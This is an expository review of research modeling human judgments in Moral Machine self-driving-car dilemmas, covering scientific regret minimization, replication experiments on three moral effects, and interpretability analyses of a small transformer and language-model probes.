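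Suppose, for example, that 25 people answer each dilemma and opinion is close to evenly divided, so the recorded share is typically off by 10 percentage points, while the simple model's true error is typically 5 points. The expected squared raw residual is then 5² + 10² = 125, four-fifths of which is noise, and the raw residuals have a correlation of only 0.45 with the true ones. If the network is typically off by 3 points, in ways unrelated to the simple model's errors, the expected squared smoothed residual is 5² + 3² = 34 and the correlation rises to 0.86.

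Agrawal and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation where they knew the true curve, a wavy polynomial. They drew points from it, added noise, and fitted both a straight line, standing for the simple theory, and a neural network. The smoothed residuals became the better guide to what the line missed when the network's average squared error fell below the noise.

### How to tell when the network is good enough

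Nobody knows f(x) for real moral judgments, so the condition cannot be checked directly. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this and instead test whether the network predicts held-out judgments better than the choice model does. On the Moral Machine data, it does once the dataset is large.

The substitute differs from the inequality because a network that predicts better than the choice model has smaller errors than that model, but its errors could still be larger than the noise. The substitute does, however, exclude a network that merely copied the choice model. Such a network would have smoothed residuals of zero everywhere, so it would satisfy the inequality and reveal nothing, but it could not predict better than the model it copied.

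The noise also varies between dilemmas because it depends on how many people answered each one. If 2,500 people had answered each dilemma in the invented example, the recorded shares would typically be off by 1 point, and the data would be a better reference than the network. Some Moral Machine dilemmas have at least that many answers. In one dilemma between old and young characters, 52.3% of 5,758 people chose to kill the group on the left, while the network predicted 40.3%. The standard error of the recorded figure is about 0.7 points, so chance cannot account for the 12-point gap. Either the network had missed something about this dilemma or the records were faulty. The algebra therefore supports SRM most strongly for dilemmas with few answers.

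SRM also requires the network's probabilities to be accurate, not just its guess about which option is more popular. Many modern networks predict choices well but are overconfident. Agrawal and colleagues compared their network's predictions with the recorded shares of people making each choice. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, almost exactly the 1 and 0 that perfect calibration would give. When the network predicted 30%, about 30% of people made that choice on average.

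### Four rounds of additions

SRM started from the hybrid model and used the network described earlier as its reference. After four rounds, the choice model matched the network's accuracy.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | AUC | Normalized AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 | 1.303 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| Round 1: six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 | 1.021 |
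| Round 2: further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 | 1.019 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 | 1.003 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 | 0.999 |
| Noise ceiling (not held out) | 80.4% | 0.890 | – |

In the first round, the largest smoothed residuals came from dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In one example from the earlier paper by Agrawal and colleagues, which used about 12.5 million judgments, the choice was between a pregnant woman and a cat. People spared the woman 77.9% of the time, while the network predicted 79.7% and the choice model predicted 41.1%.

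The choice model's weights explain the mistake. The model penalizes saving the woman because she is crossing illegally and because the car must swerve to save her. Together, these penalties exceed the difference between her weight and the cat's. An additive model cannot relax the penalties only in this kind of dilemma, so Agrawal and colleagues added a deontological feature that favors the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals.

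Another group of large residuals involved age. When the car was headed for a man and could swerve into a boy, 11.3% of people saved the man. The network predicted 9.7% and the choice model 41.7%. Species and age were two of the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the game, and Agrawal and colleagues added features for all six at once.

They also gave the six contrasts to the network as extra inputs. This improved the network when it had little training data but made no visible difference when it had a lot, probably because the original network had already learned to make these distinctions from the list of characters.

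The second round introduced finer contrasts, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, and divided the age contrast into young against adult, adult against old, and young against old. It also corrected a side effect of the first round. The new rule in favor of humans had made the model worse at dilemmas between criminals and animals, so these received a feature of their own. (Agrawal and colleagues later tested this effect and two others in new experiments.)

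The third and fourth rounds combined the contrasts with the position of the car and the crossing signals. For example, one three-way feature applies when the dilemma is between humans and animals and the car is headed toward humans who are crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues let the modeler decide when to stop, and they stopped when the choice model's scores were as close as possible to the network's.

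The two models are equally accurate overall but disagree about some dilemmas. In the last set of residuals that Agrawal and colleagues list, the choice model and the network differ by 25 to 28 points on the five dilemmas with the largest gaps, and the data are close to the network's predictions on all five. None of these dilemmas has more than 359 answers, so they barely affect the overall score.

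### How much is 1.2 points worth?

Four rounds of SRM raised the hybrid model's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%. This closed a quarter of the gap between the hybrid model and the noise ceiling, or somewhat more if the ceiling is too high, as it probably is. The hybrid model's two original rules, about swerving and illegal crossing, had raised the utilitarian model's accuracy by 3.7 points, and researchers knew about both before anyone trained a network.

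An average over all dilemmas can hide large improvements in a few. Suppose that 70% of people save the human in some dilemma and the model predicts that most will save the pet. Its accuracy on that dilemma is 30%, and correcting the prediction raises it to 70%. Dilemmas like this one would make up only 3% of the judgments if they accounted for the whole gain. The hybrid model was already almost as good as the network at predicting a typical choice, but it was badly wrong about whether people apply the same penalty for jaywalking when the alternative is to kill a person.

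The size of each step is less certain than it appears in the table. In the earlier paper, the six contrasts alone raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, closing most of the gap to the network's 77.4%. In the later paper, they closed a third of the gap. The later paper used more data and held out whole dilemmas rather than individual judgments, and either change could have affected the result. Agrawal and colleagues described the first version as "only a limited application" of their method and suggested trying it where the gap between theory and network is larger.

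### The dilemma in which 649 people killed the humans

Agrawal and colleagues show why raw residuals mislead by examining the hybrid model's largest one. In that dilemma, a car is headed toward a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. There is no crossing signal. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people let the car kill the four humans. The choice model predicted that 11.5% would do so, and the network predicted 16.8%.

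Agrawal and colleagues then looked for similar dilemmas, with the same kinds of people in the car's path, the same number of dogs or cats in the other lane, no signal, and at least fifty answers. They found 44 others, in which the share of respondents who chose to kill the humans ranged from 11.3% to 25.5%. They conclude that the data for the odd dilemma are noisy and that the choice model should not be changed to fit them.

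That conclusion is surely right, but the "noise" here cannot be the random variation among people that the algebra describes. If the true share were 16.8%, the standard error for 649 independent answers would be about 1.5 points, and the recorded figure is 56 standard errors away. Random variation would not produce a gap that large even once in millions of dilemmas.

The number of answers is also suspicious. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the game drew its human-against-pet line-ups at random, two per session. Under those rules, this particular group of four people should have faced one dog and three cats fewer than a hundred times in the whole dataset, across all arrangements of lanes, passengers and signals. Yet this arrangement alone has 649 answers. Players could repeat the game, but each session drew new dilemmas, so ordinary repeat play would not explain the excess.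 The cause could be a person or program that submitted the same answer hundreds of times, or a fault in the records. Agrawal and colleagues do not trace it.

Two of the largest raw residuals in later rounds also come from dilemmas where the results look implausibly close to unanimous. In one, none of 1,124 people chose to kill the group on the left, although the network predicted that 44.2% would. In the other, about one person in 890 did, although the network predicted 27.2%.

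SRM dealt with these cases well, though not for the reason given in its derivation. The network predicts responses to each dilemma partly from what people did in similar ones, so a few hundred strange answers barely change its predictions. But it will also smooth away a true exception, a dilemma about which people really do feel differently. The smoothed residual alone doesn't show whether the network has removed strange answers or a true exception. For the dog and three cats, we can tell from the separate comparison with 44 similar dilemmas and from the lack of any plausible reason why nearly everyone would sacrifice these four people in particular.

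The second-largest raw residual is a less extreme case. An old woman and a pregnant woman are crossing illegally in front of the car, and a dog and a cat are crossing legally in the other lane. The choice model predicted that 59.1% of people would kill the women, and the network predicted 25.8%. Of the 924 people who responded, 5.1% did. In twelve similar dilemmas, the share was between 14.7% and 35.8%. The choice model's prediction was too high compared with both the data and the network's prediction, but its error is probably closer to 33 points than to the raw residual of 54. A researcher who went through the raw residuals in order of size would give this one too much priority.

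### Could a researcher have found the features without a network?

Agrawal and colleagues compared SRM with a more conventional search, Bayesian variable selection. They started with a logistic regression that included the hybrid model's features along with two-way and three-way interactions, 1,562 features in all. Each weight had a prior centered on zero. They fitted the model, removed every feature whose weight might plausibly be zero, and repeated these steps until every remaining feature was significant.

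The conventional search took fourteen fits to reduce its list to 181 features. Its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 75.8%, only slightly better than the hybrid model's 75.6%. The first round of SRM reached 76.0% with 28 weights. The conventional search also produced features that are hard to connect with any moral idea. Its largest three-way weight is negative and applies when a woman, a pregnant woman and a male doctor appear together.

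Agrawal and colleagues say the search failed because a contrast such as humans against animals is at least as complex as a twenty-way interaction of the original inputs. A search limited to three-way interactions could not find it, and one that included twenty-way interactions would be impossible to run. Automatic selection from the raw inputs is therefore not a serious alternative to the network. But a researcher could have read how the Moral Machine generates its dilemmas and added the six contrasts by hand, so the failed search does not show that a network was necessary.

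The features from the second round also resemble the game's design. The supplement by Awad and colleagues shows that the game created its age dilemmas by pairing children with adults, adults with the elderly, and children with the elderly, which are exactly the three divisions that the second round introduced. The game created its status dilemmas from three levels: pregnant women, doctors and executives at the top, ordinary men and women in the middle, and homeless people and criminals at the bottom. Most of the final model's 21 contrasts match these pairings, and the clearest exception is criminals against animals. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless describe contrasts such as pregnant women against other people as ones that the designers did not explicitly manipulate.

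Agrawal and colleagues reply that players were not told about the contrasts, so if adding them improves predictions, players must have been sensitive to them. This is a good reply to the charge that the features are artifacts, because if everyone had just added up the values of the characters, a feature marking the type of dilemma would have received a weight of zero, however the designers had chosen the dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues connect the result to the psychologist Amos Tversky's work on how people judge similarity. When two groups differ in one obvious respect, that respect may count for more than it would in a mixed comparison.

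The reply gives weaker support to the claim that people everywhere reason with these contrasts. Players saw a summary of their preferences on the game's factors at the end of each session, so anyone who played again knew what the game was comparing. Nearly every dilemma also isolated a single contrast, which might have taught even new players to look for one. Awad and colleagues found similar main effects when they used only each player's first completed session, but that check covered average effects, not the extra influence of a contrast.

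The network was most helpful in later rounds, for finding the subtler combinations. In the first round, three of the five largest raw residuals were cases where the data and the network nearly agreed, so a researcher who ignored the network would have found many of the same dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues note that the raw and smoothed lists overlapped at first and then diverged. By the last round, all five of the largest raw residuals came from dilemmas where the network's predictions were also far from the data, and the useful cases appeared only in the smoothed list.

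### The person who names the features

Researchers have to work out for themselves what the dilemmas in a list of residuals have in common. For example, they have to notice that a dilemma between a pregnant woman and a cat and one between a doctor and a dog both pit humans against animals. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, call this "the method of staring". They consider it one of two reasons why few researchers have adopted scientific regret minimization (SRM), along with the amount of data needed to train the network. Their own version uses a general model of human behavior as the reference and a language model to revise the theory.

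Agrawal and colleagues list automating the human step as future work, but they also defend keeping a person involved. A person can relate a new feature to earlier research, as they did with Tversky's, and can reject a pattern that predicts well for the wrong reason. They cite a study of medical images in which networks relied on information specific to the hospital that supplied each image, which improved their predictions but was unrelated to the disease.

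This safeguard works only if the researcher can recognize a spurious pattern. A researcher will readily accept a feature like "humans against animals" because it makes moral sense, but it is also a label for one of the game's categories of dilemma. It may not help to predict choices between groups that the game did not assemble. Different researchers might also examine the same residuals and name different features. One could attribute the first group of errors to a missing rule that favors humans, and another to a missing exception to the penalty for illegal crossing. Either feature would correct the predictions for those dilemmas, but the two would lead to different predictions elsewhere.

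### What the finished weights mean

Agrawal and colleagues call the final model entirely interpretable and publish all 211 of its weights, 22 from the hybrid model and nine for each of the 21 contrasts. They argue that its success shows a model can be both accurate and interpretable if someone supplies the right features. The final model is an improvement on the network because anyone can trace which named features produced a prediction.

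Single weights are much harder to interpret in the final model. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, while an old man has 0.271 and a homeless person 0.208. The model still does not predict that people will save the dog over the old man, because most of the preference for humans is now in the features that contrast humans with animals, rather than in the characters' own weights. The value of saving one more character of a given type therefore depends on who else is in the dilemma, and can no longer be read from that character's weight alone.

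Many of the features also overlap. In a dilemma between humans and animals, the car is always headed for one group or the other. The general feature for this contrast therefore contains the same information as two specific ones combined, one for a car headed toward the humans and one for a car headed toward the animals. The specific features have weights of 0.828 and −0.207, and their difference, 1.035, matches the general feature's weight of 1.034 apart from rounding. The same holds for all 21 contrasts. A researcher could raise one of the three weights, adjust the other two, and leave every prediction unchanged, so the data can determine the features' combined effect but not how much each one matters by itself.

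Agrawal and colleagues also question a more basic assumption, that people add up values and choose by the logistic rule. They kept this assumption throughout and revised only the list of features. If it is wrong, SRM will keep adding features to compensate. They suggest that future work look for a systematic way to choose the form of the model as well.

One possible flaw in the form is that it fits a single set of weights to everybody. For example, half of all players might care only about who is crossing legally and the other half only about saving humans over pets, with each player giving that one concern a weight of 4. If two sides differ only in legality, players who care about the law choose the legal side 98% of the time and the rest split evenly, so 74% choose it overall. If the sides differ only in species, 74% choose the human. An additive model fitted to these two results would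 predict that 89% would save a human crossing legally over a pet crossing illegally. The actual figure would be 98%, because both groups favor the human.

A researcher would find a residual of nine points and might add a feature for the combination of law and species. The new feature would improve the predictions, even though no player in the example combines the two considerations. The hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues could represent this situation because it gives every player separate weights, but it has no features for contrasts. To find out whether individual players show an interaction or it appears only in the pooled answers, a researcher would have to compare the same people's answers when legality and species differ separately and when they differ together.

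## Three effects found in the data and tested in new experiments

Researchers using SRM search a great many residuals, so some of the patterns they find may be accidents of one dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three patterns on new people. They preregistered the experiments, filing their plans publicly before collecting any data.

The researchers recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and planned to have 1,956 left after exclusions. Each person received 50 cents for judging 28 dilemmas. Fourteen of these tested the three effects, and nine were included for variety. The other five were attention checks, in which the participant could save everyone or kill everyone. They excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone more than once.

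### Criminals against dogs

Agrawal and colleagues call the first effect criminal dehumanization. The first round of SRM had added an extra preference for humans over animals to the model, but much of that extra preference disappeared when the human was a criminal.

An additive model can't produce this pattern just by giving criminals a low weight, because the same weights must fit every choice. Suppose 70% of people would save a man over a criminal and 85% would save a man over a dog. By the logistic rule, the man's value is 0.85 above the criminal's and 1.73 above the dog's. The criminal must therefore be worth 0.88 more than the dog, and 71% of people should save the criminal over the dog. If only 50% do, no set of weights fits all three results. The model needs another term, such as a bonus of about 0.9 for any human other than a criminal when the alternative is an animal.

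In the experiment, participants chose between a dog and one person, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The dilemmas also varied the crossing signal and whether the car was headed for the person or the dog. Depending on the version, participants saved the criminal 63% to 78% of the time and the other people 79% to 91% of the time. The criminal did significantly worse in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. (Agrawal and colleagues give the range as 11% to 28%, which is the reduction relative to the other person's rate.)

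They explain the result as moral exclusion, the psychologist Susan Opotow's term for placing someone outside the group that is entitled to compassion. They also consider that people may want criminals to suffer for what they did, or may think society loses less when a criminal dies. They believe both motives were present but that the criminal's low weight already accounts for them.

The experiment cannot distinguish exclusion from a low weight, because no participant had to choose between a criminal and another person. If people valued criminals less in every situation, they would also save them less often when the alternative was a dog. The evidence for exclusion comes from the model fitted to the Moral Machine data. In a dilemma with one person, one dog and no signal, where the car is headed for the person, the published weights put a man 1.44 above the dog and a criminal 0.15 below it.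 With these weights, the model predicts that 81% will save the man and 46% the criminal, close to the recorded 79% and 44%. The criminal's lower weight accounts for only 0.43 of the difference between the two people, and the features that apply when criminals are set against animals account for the other 1.15.

Agrawal and colleagues describe this as removing the "human" label from criminals, but the model removes only part of the label's effect. In this dilemma, the features for humans against animals add 1.86 to the criminal's side, and the features for criminals subtract 1.15. "Exclusion" describes the new participants even less accurately, since most of them saved the criminal in every version. In the same dilemmas on the Moral Machine website, 37% to 56% of players saved the criminal. The new participants also saved the other three people over the dog more often than the website's players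 did, perhaps because the attention checks removed careless participants.

Other analyses of the Moral Machine data also rank criminals near the bottom. When Awad and colleagues compared characters who appeared alone, criminals ranked below dogs and just above cats. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on the data and estimated that adding a criminal to a group lowers the probability of saving it by 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for a cat. These estimates come from the same players, so they don't count as replications.

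Studies that don't involve cars provide more independent evidence. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, asked Americans how much moral concern various beings deserve, on a scale from 0 to 3. Villains (a murderer, a terrorist and a child molester) averaged 0.46, while animals such as chickens and fish averaged 1.16 and plants 1.05. In *The developmental origins of moral concern* (Neldner, Crimston and colleagues, 2018), 151 children aged 4 to 10 sorted pictures by how much they cared about each one, and cared less about villains than about objects such as plates. These results make it more plausible that wrongdoers can rank below animals, but the villains in the adult study had committed far worse crimes than the word "criminal" implies. Neither study tests whether criminals lose a bonus that other people receive.

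People also differ in how they regard wrongdoers. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) found that two groups of unusually altruistic people had more concern for villains than a comparison group did. The average drop in the criminal's rate may therefore combine a large drop among some participants with no drop among others. Agrawal and colleagues compared pooled shares, which cannot show how the effect varied among participants.

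### Children who cross illegally

The second effect is age of responsibility. Players penalized children less for crossing against the signal when the children were alone than when an adult was crossing with them.

An additive model cannot represent this effect. If a girl is worth 1.4, an old woman is worth 0.7, and crossing illegally subtracts 0.5, then a girl crossing illegally is ahead of the old woman by 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the model predicts that 55% of people will save her. Adding a younger woman, worth 1.0, to each side raises both totals equally, so the prediction stays at 55%. To make the two cases differ, the model needs a term for groups that cross illegally and contain only children. If that term cancels the penalty, the lead when the girl is alone rises to 0.7, and the model predicts that 67% will save her.

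The experiment used pairs of dilemmas like these, with male and female characters. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that adding an adult to each side would matter in the four pairs where the young side crossed illegally but not in the other eight. The difference was significant in three of those four pairs and not significant in seven of the other eight.

According to the paper's text, participants penalized children less when no adult was with them. But by the headings in the supplementary table, participants saved the young side more often when an adult was present. The headings are probably swapped, since the results otherwise resemble the Moral Machine data. The researchers' chi-squared test can't resolve the discrepancy because it detects a difference in either direction. The table below follows the text and shows how many percentage points more often people saved the young side when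 the child was alone. Each pair gives the number for male characters first, then female.

| Car headed for | Young side crossing | Moral Machine | New experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young side | Legally | 0, 2 | 6, 4 |
| Young side | No signal | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Young side | Illegally | 12, 13 | 7, 5 |
| Old side | Legally | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Old side | No signal | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Old side | Illegally | 12, 11 | 6, 8 |

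The pattern is clear in the Moral Machine data, but in the new experiment it is clear only when the car is headed for the old side. When the car is headed for the child, the gap is about as large for legal crossings as for illegal ones, which the theory does not predict.

The count of successful predictions obscures this problem because the researchers treated a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Such a result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a substantial one. For a girl crossing legally in front of the car, the gap was 4 points and not significant, but the data would fit a true gap anywhere from about −1 to 9 points. That range includes every gap the researchers counted as a success.

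Agrawal and colleagues chose their sample sizes to have a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as those in the Moral Machine data. The new gaps were about half that size. If the shares were near those for illegal crossings in front of the car, a true gap of six points would be significant only about half the time with 489 judgments per dilemma. It would be better to test directly whether the gap is larger for illegal crossings than for legal ones.

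Agrawal and colleagues explain the effect with the philosopher Carlos Nino's consensual theory of punishment, which holds that people who knowingly break a law consent to losing some of its protection. Children often lack *mens rea*, the awareness of doing wrong that criminal law usually requires for a conviction. On this account, children who cross illegally keep the protection that an adult would partly give up.

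The data count against a simpler explanation, that people add a penalty for each person who crosses illegally. Kim and colleagues' model adds such a penalty, so it would penalize a child and an adult crossing illegally twice as much as a child alone. But it would also predict that when the old side crosses illegally, adding a second lawbreaker to that side makes people more likely to save the young side. This did not happen in either dataset.

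Alternatively, an extra adult on each side might make the difference in age less striking. This should reduce the preference for the young whatever the signal shows. The Moral Machine data largely rule out this explanation, but the new results for cars headed toward the child fit it about as well as they fit the legal explanation.

Shared blame is an unlikely explanation. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (2022) found that people usually punish an individual less when several people caused a harm together, which would make them more lenient toward the pair. It also found no such reduction for victimless acts, which jaywalking resembles.

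The design cannot show whether people excuse children because they think children don't understand the rule or because they are reluctant to penalize a child for anything. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying what the pedestrians knew, for instance by including an adult who could not have seen the signal. If blame depends on knowingly breaking the rule, people should excuse that adult too.

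### When no signal shows who is at fault

The third effect, asymmetric responsibility, appears in choices between a man and a woman or between a large person and an athlete. Players generally favored the woman and the athlete. When the car was headed for one of them and there was no signal, the chance that players saved that character was about halfway between the chances for legal and illegal crossings. When the car was headed for the man or the large person, again with no signal, the chance was much closer to the one for illegal crossings. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people don't give less-valued individuals the benefit of the doubt.

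The experiment measured how far the share without a signal fell below the halfway point. For less-valued characters, the shortfall was 8 to 12 points, compared with 16 to 20 points in the Moral Machine data, and all four differences in the experiment were significant. None of the four differences for favored characters was significant, so all eight predictions held.

In an additive model, the value of a person without a signal must be exactly halfway between the values for legal and illegal crossings. When one side crosses legally the other crosses illegally, so a penalty of 1.1 puts a person 1.1 ahead in one case and 1.1 behind in the other. But the experiment compared percentages, and the logistic curve does not preserve halfway points, as this example shows:

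| Person in the car's path | Legal | No signal | Illegal | Halfway between legal and illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the other person | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1.4 behind the other person | 43% | 20% | 8% | 25% |

Here the purely additive model puts the less-valued person 5 points below the halfway mark and the other person exactly on it. The penalty of 1.1 is close to the main weight for crossing signals in Agrawal and colleagues' finished model. If the new participants gave signals similar weight, the curve alone would explain about half of the shortfall in the experiment. The larger shortfall in the Moral Machine data is harder to explain this way. To reproduce it, a model needs a term that applies only when a less-valued person is in the car's path and there is no signal. In the example, a further penalty of 0.6 would lower the 20% to 12%, 13 points below the halfway mark.

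Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the cause is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret unclear facts to suit the conclusion they want. Participants may start by assuming that the person in the car's path is at fault. They may then treat the missing signal as a reason for doubt if they want to save that person, and otherwise keep their first assumption. The experiment did not test this conjecture, because the researchers did not ask participants who they thought was at fault.

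A simpler explanation is that participants let the car continue unless they see a good reason to swerve, such as saving a favored person or someone who is crossing legally. When a less-valued person crosses where there is no signal, participants see neither reason, so they don't need to form a belief about fault. If participants said they had no idea who was at fault but still let the less-valued person die, that would favor this explanation over motivated reasoning.

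### New people, same dilemmas

The experiments make it much less likely that the original patterns came from faulty records on the website or from the kind of people who chose to visit a game about self-driving cars, since the new answers were collected separately from participants who had not sought out the game. For criminals, the drop appeared in every comparison, which is strong evidence that the effect is not an accident of the original dataset.

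Agrawal and colleagues built the new dilemmas with the Moral Machine website's own design tool, so participants again saw labeled characters, certain deaths and only two options. If one of these features causes an effect, a replication that keeps the feature will reproduce the effect. For example, Bigman and Gray found the preference for women again when they asked two-option questions, but not when they allowed equal treatment.

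An equal-treatment option might also weaken the third effect, which depends on comparing people by sex or fitness. The first effect might change if participants learned what the criminal had done, since they might treat a shoplifter very differently from a murderer. A researcher could test the second effect by describing a child and an adult who break some other rule together, such as a ban on trespassing, and asking how much blame each deserves. No independent study seems to have retested any of the three effects in such a way, so the evidence for them remains limited to forced choices about whom a car should kill.

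## Looking inside networks that have learned moral choices

SRM uses only a neural network's predictions, so researchers don't need to examine the network itself. Another approach is to look inside the network for the parts that produce its choices. Goel and colleagues tried this in 2026 with a network small enough to analyze in detail, and other researchers have applied related methods to language models.

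### A transformer built for dilemmas

Goel and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Moral Machine choices. It has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. This one uses 23 tokens for each side of the dilemma, one for each kind of character and the rest, it seems, for circumstances such as the crossing signal. An extra token collects information from the other 46. In each layer, components called attention heads update each token's list with a weighted mix of information from the other tokens, and a block of simple units then transforms each list separately. The network computes its prediction from the extra token's final list.

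Each of the 46 lists has 64 numbers, of which 32 encode who the character is, 16 how many there are, and 16 which side they are on. This is a structured prior. The code for a girl is the same on both sides and for any number of girls, so a choice about one girl on the left also provides information about three girls on the right. The assumption is weaker than the choice model's, because later layers can combine the three codes in any way. A girl can still count for more on one side than on the other, and the trained network's answers did depend on the order of the sides. Goel and colleagues corrected this by running each dilemma in both orders and averaging:

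P(save B) = ½ [f(A, B) + 1 − f(B, A)]

Here f is the network's probability of saving the group listed second. Suppose the network gives B a 70% chance of being saved when B is listed second, and gives A a 40% chance when A is listed second, which leaves 60% for B. The averaged prediction for B is 65%. The hybrid choice model doesn't need this averaging because it is symmetric by design.

### Why 77.1% is hard to compare

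The network correctly predicted 77.1% of choices in dilemmas outside its training data. A larger version reached 77.5%, but Goel and colleagues kept the smaller one because it was easier to analyze. Their result is not directly comparable to the 76.8% that Agrawal and colleagues reported for their network, because the tests differed. Agrawal and colleagues used only pedestrian dilemmas. Goel and colleagues used 5.4 million judgments by players who had filled in the website's survey, and tested the network on 1.7 million dilemmas that appeared only once.

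Testing on these dilemmas prevents a network from scoring well by memorizing, but it also changes the mix of cases. The game has far more line-ups for number dilemmas than for age dilemmas, so dilemmas that appear only once will include many about numbers and few about age. That could make the test easier or harder. The accuracy of Agrawal and colleagues' network fell by 0.6 points between their two papers, twice the difference between that network and the transformer. Their noise ceiling also doesn't apply to the new test.

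Other accuracies reported for Moral Machine data are even less comparable. Kim and colleagues tested their model on later answers from the same people it was trained on. The 98.2% accuracy that Noothigattu and colleagues report is how often a single summary model picked the same option as the many voter models it condensed, not how often it predicted human choices. To find out whether the transformer predicts better than a choice model, a researcher would have to train and test both on the same dilemmas, and Goel and colleagues report no such comparison.

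### The average effect of each character

Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and ran them through the network. They then used a regression to estimate how the presence of each kind of character in a group changed the probability of saving that group, holding constant the number of individuals on each side.

| Character | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
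| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man or woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Old woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

Because group size is constant, the −0.10 is the effect of replacing someone else with a criminal. Adding a criminal would also make the group larger, which might shift the network's output in the group's favor.

The researchers controlled the inputs, so these are causal effects on the network, not on people. The four characters at the top are also the four that players spared most often in Awad and colleagues' analysis, so the network has learned the main pattern in the data. The averages do not show whether it has learned anything subtler. For example, the average for criminals combines dilemmas where the alternative is a person with dilemmas where it is an animal, so it cannot show whether criminals lose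 extra value when the alternative is an animal, as Agrawal and colleagues found. A researcher could check by running the network on three dilemmas: a man against a dog, a criminal against a dog, and a man against a criminal.

### Attention that correlates with a bias

Goel and colleagues also tried to locate the layer in which each preference arises. They generated dilemmas that isolate one contrast, such as humans against animals, and gave each attention head a score:

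importance = variance of attention × |correlation of attention with bias|

"Attention" here means the weights a head puts on the tokens, and "bias" means the network's preference for the favored group. A head scores high if its attention varies a lot and rises or falls with the bias.

By this measure, the preference against criminals is almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals is mostly in the second. Age and social role involve both layers. Goel and colleagues suggest that the network can identify a criminal from a single token but must combine several to distinguish humans from animals. (They call the preference against criminals "legality", but it concerns criminals, not people who cross illegally.)

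The scores do not establish this, because attention can correlate with a bias without causing it. A head's attention might shift whenever a criminal appears, even if later parts of the network do not use the result. The explanation is also doubtful, since a dog's token identifies it as a dog just as directly as a criminal's token identifies a criminal. Goel and colleagues propose reducing the bias against criminals by fixing the attention weights of one head in the first layer, but they do not report trying it. This would be a good test of their claim, because if the head is responsible, the bias against criminals should shrink while the preference for humans remains.

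Their method for explaining single predictions also needs careful reading. It divides the credit for a prediction among the 46 tokens, using attention weights and the output's sensitivity to each weight. For a choice between three men and three criminals, the "criminal" token received 27% of the credit. The tokens for male and female doctors received 3% each, although the dilemma contained no doctors, because absent characters keep their tokens with a count of zero. Goel and colleagues describe the doctors as secondary support for the decision, but an equal division would give every token about 2%, so only the criminals' share clearly stands out.

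### Removing 45 neurons

The most direct test was circuit probing, a method that Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced in 2024. It searches for a small set of neurons that carry a particular piece of information, then removes them to see whether the network's behavior changes.

Goel and colleagues compared characters in pairs to work out how much each one counts for the network, setting a man's weight to 1. They added up these weights on each side of real dilemmas and labeled each dilemma by the side with the higher total. They then searched the 256 neurons in the second layer's block for a small set whose output separated the two labels, and found a set of 45. They could recover the correct label about 95% of the time from the output of these neurons alone.

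The whole network's choices agreed with the labels in 92.1% of dilemmas. Removing the 45 neurons lowered agreement to 90.8%, a drop of 1.2 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Always choosing the more common label would have given 77.7%, so the drop was 8.3% of the whole network's 14.4-point lead over this baseline. Removing 45 randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The 45 neurons therefore contribute to the choice, and they carry nearly all the information needed to recover the labels. But removing them leaves most of the network's agreement with the labels intact, so other parts of the network must carry this information too. For instance, the first layer's results can bypass this block.

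The 8.3% also depends on an unusual baseline. The weighted sum favored the right-hand side in only 22.3% of dilemmas, although random assignment to sides should give about half. Goel and colleagues do not explain the imbalance. The same loss would be about 3% of the margin if measured from a baseline of 50%.

The 92.1% agreement is more informative than the 45 neurons. The labels came from a weighted sum, so adding up characters matches the side the network chose in all but about 8% of cases. Interactions between characters can have reversed at most that share of choices, and some of the disagreements may instead come from imperfect weights or the crossing signal. This is consistent with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that a simple choice model predicts nearly as well as a network. But comparing only the chosen side misses any interaction that strengthens a preference without reversing it,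 such as one that raises a probability from 60% to 90%. Labels that favor one side so often are also easier to match by chance.

### Directions for moral foundations in language models

Language models learn from text rather than from a record of choices, and their inputs have no separate codes for who is involved, how many there are or which side they are on. Researchers instead look for patterns in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token in each layer.

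Several studies look for the categories of moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. A common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a label. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a separate probe for each of six foundations in each of 16 layers to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) notes and the 45 neurons illustrate.

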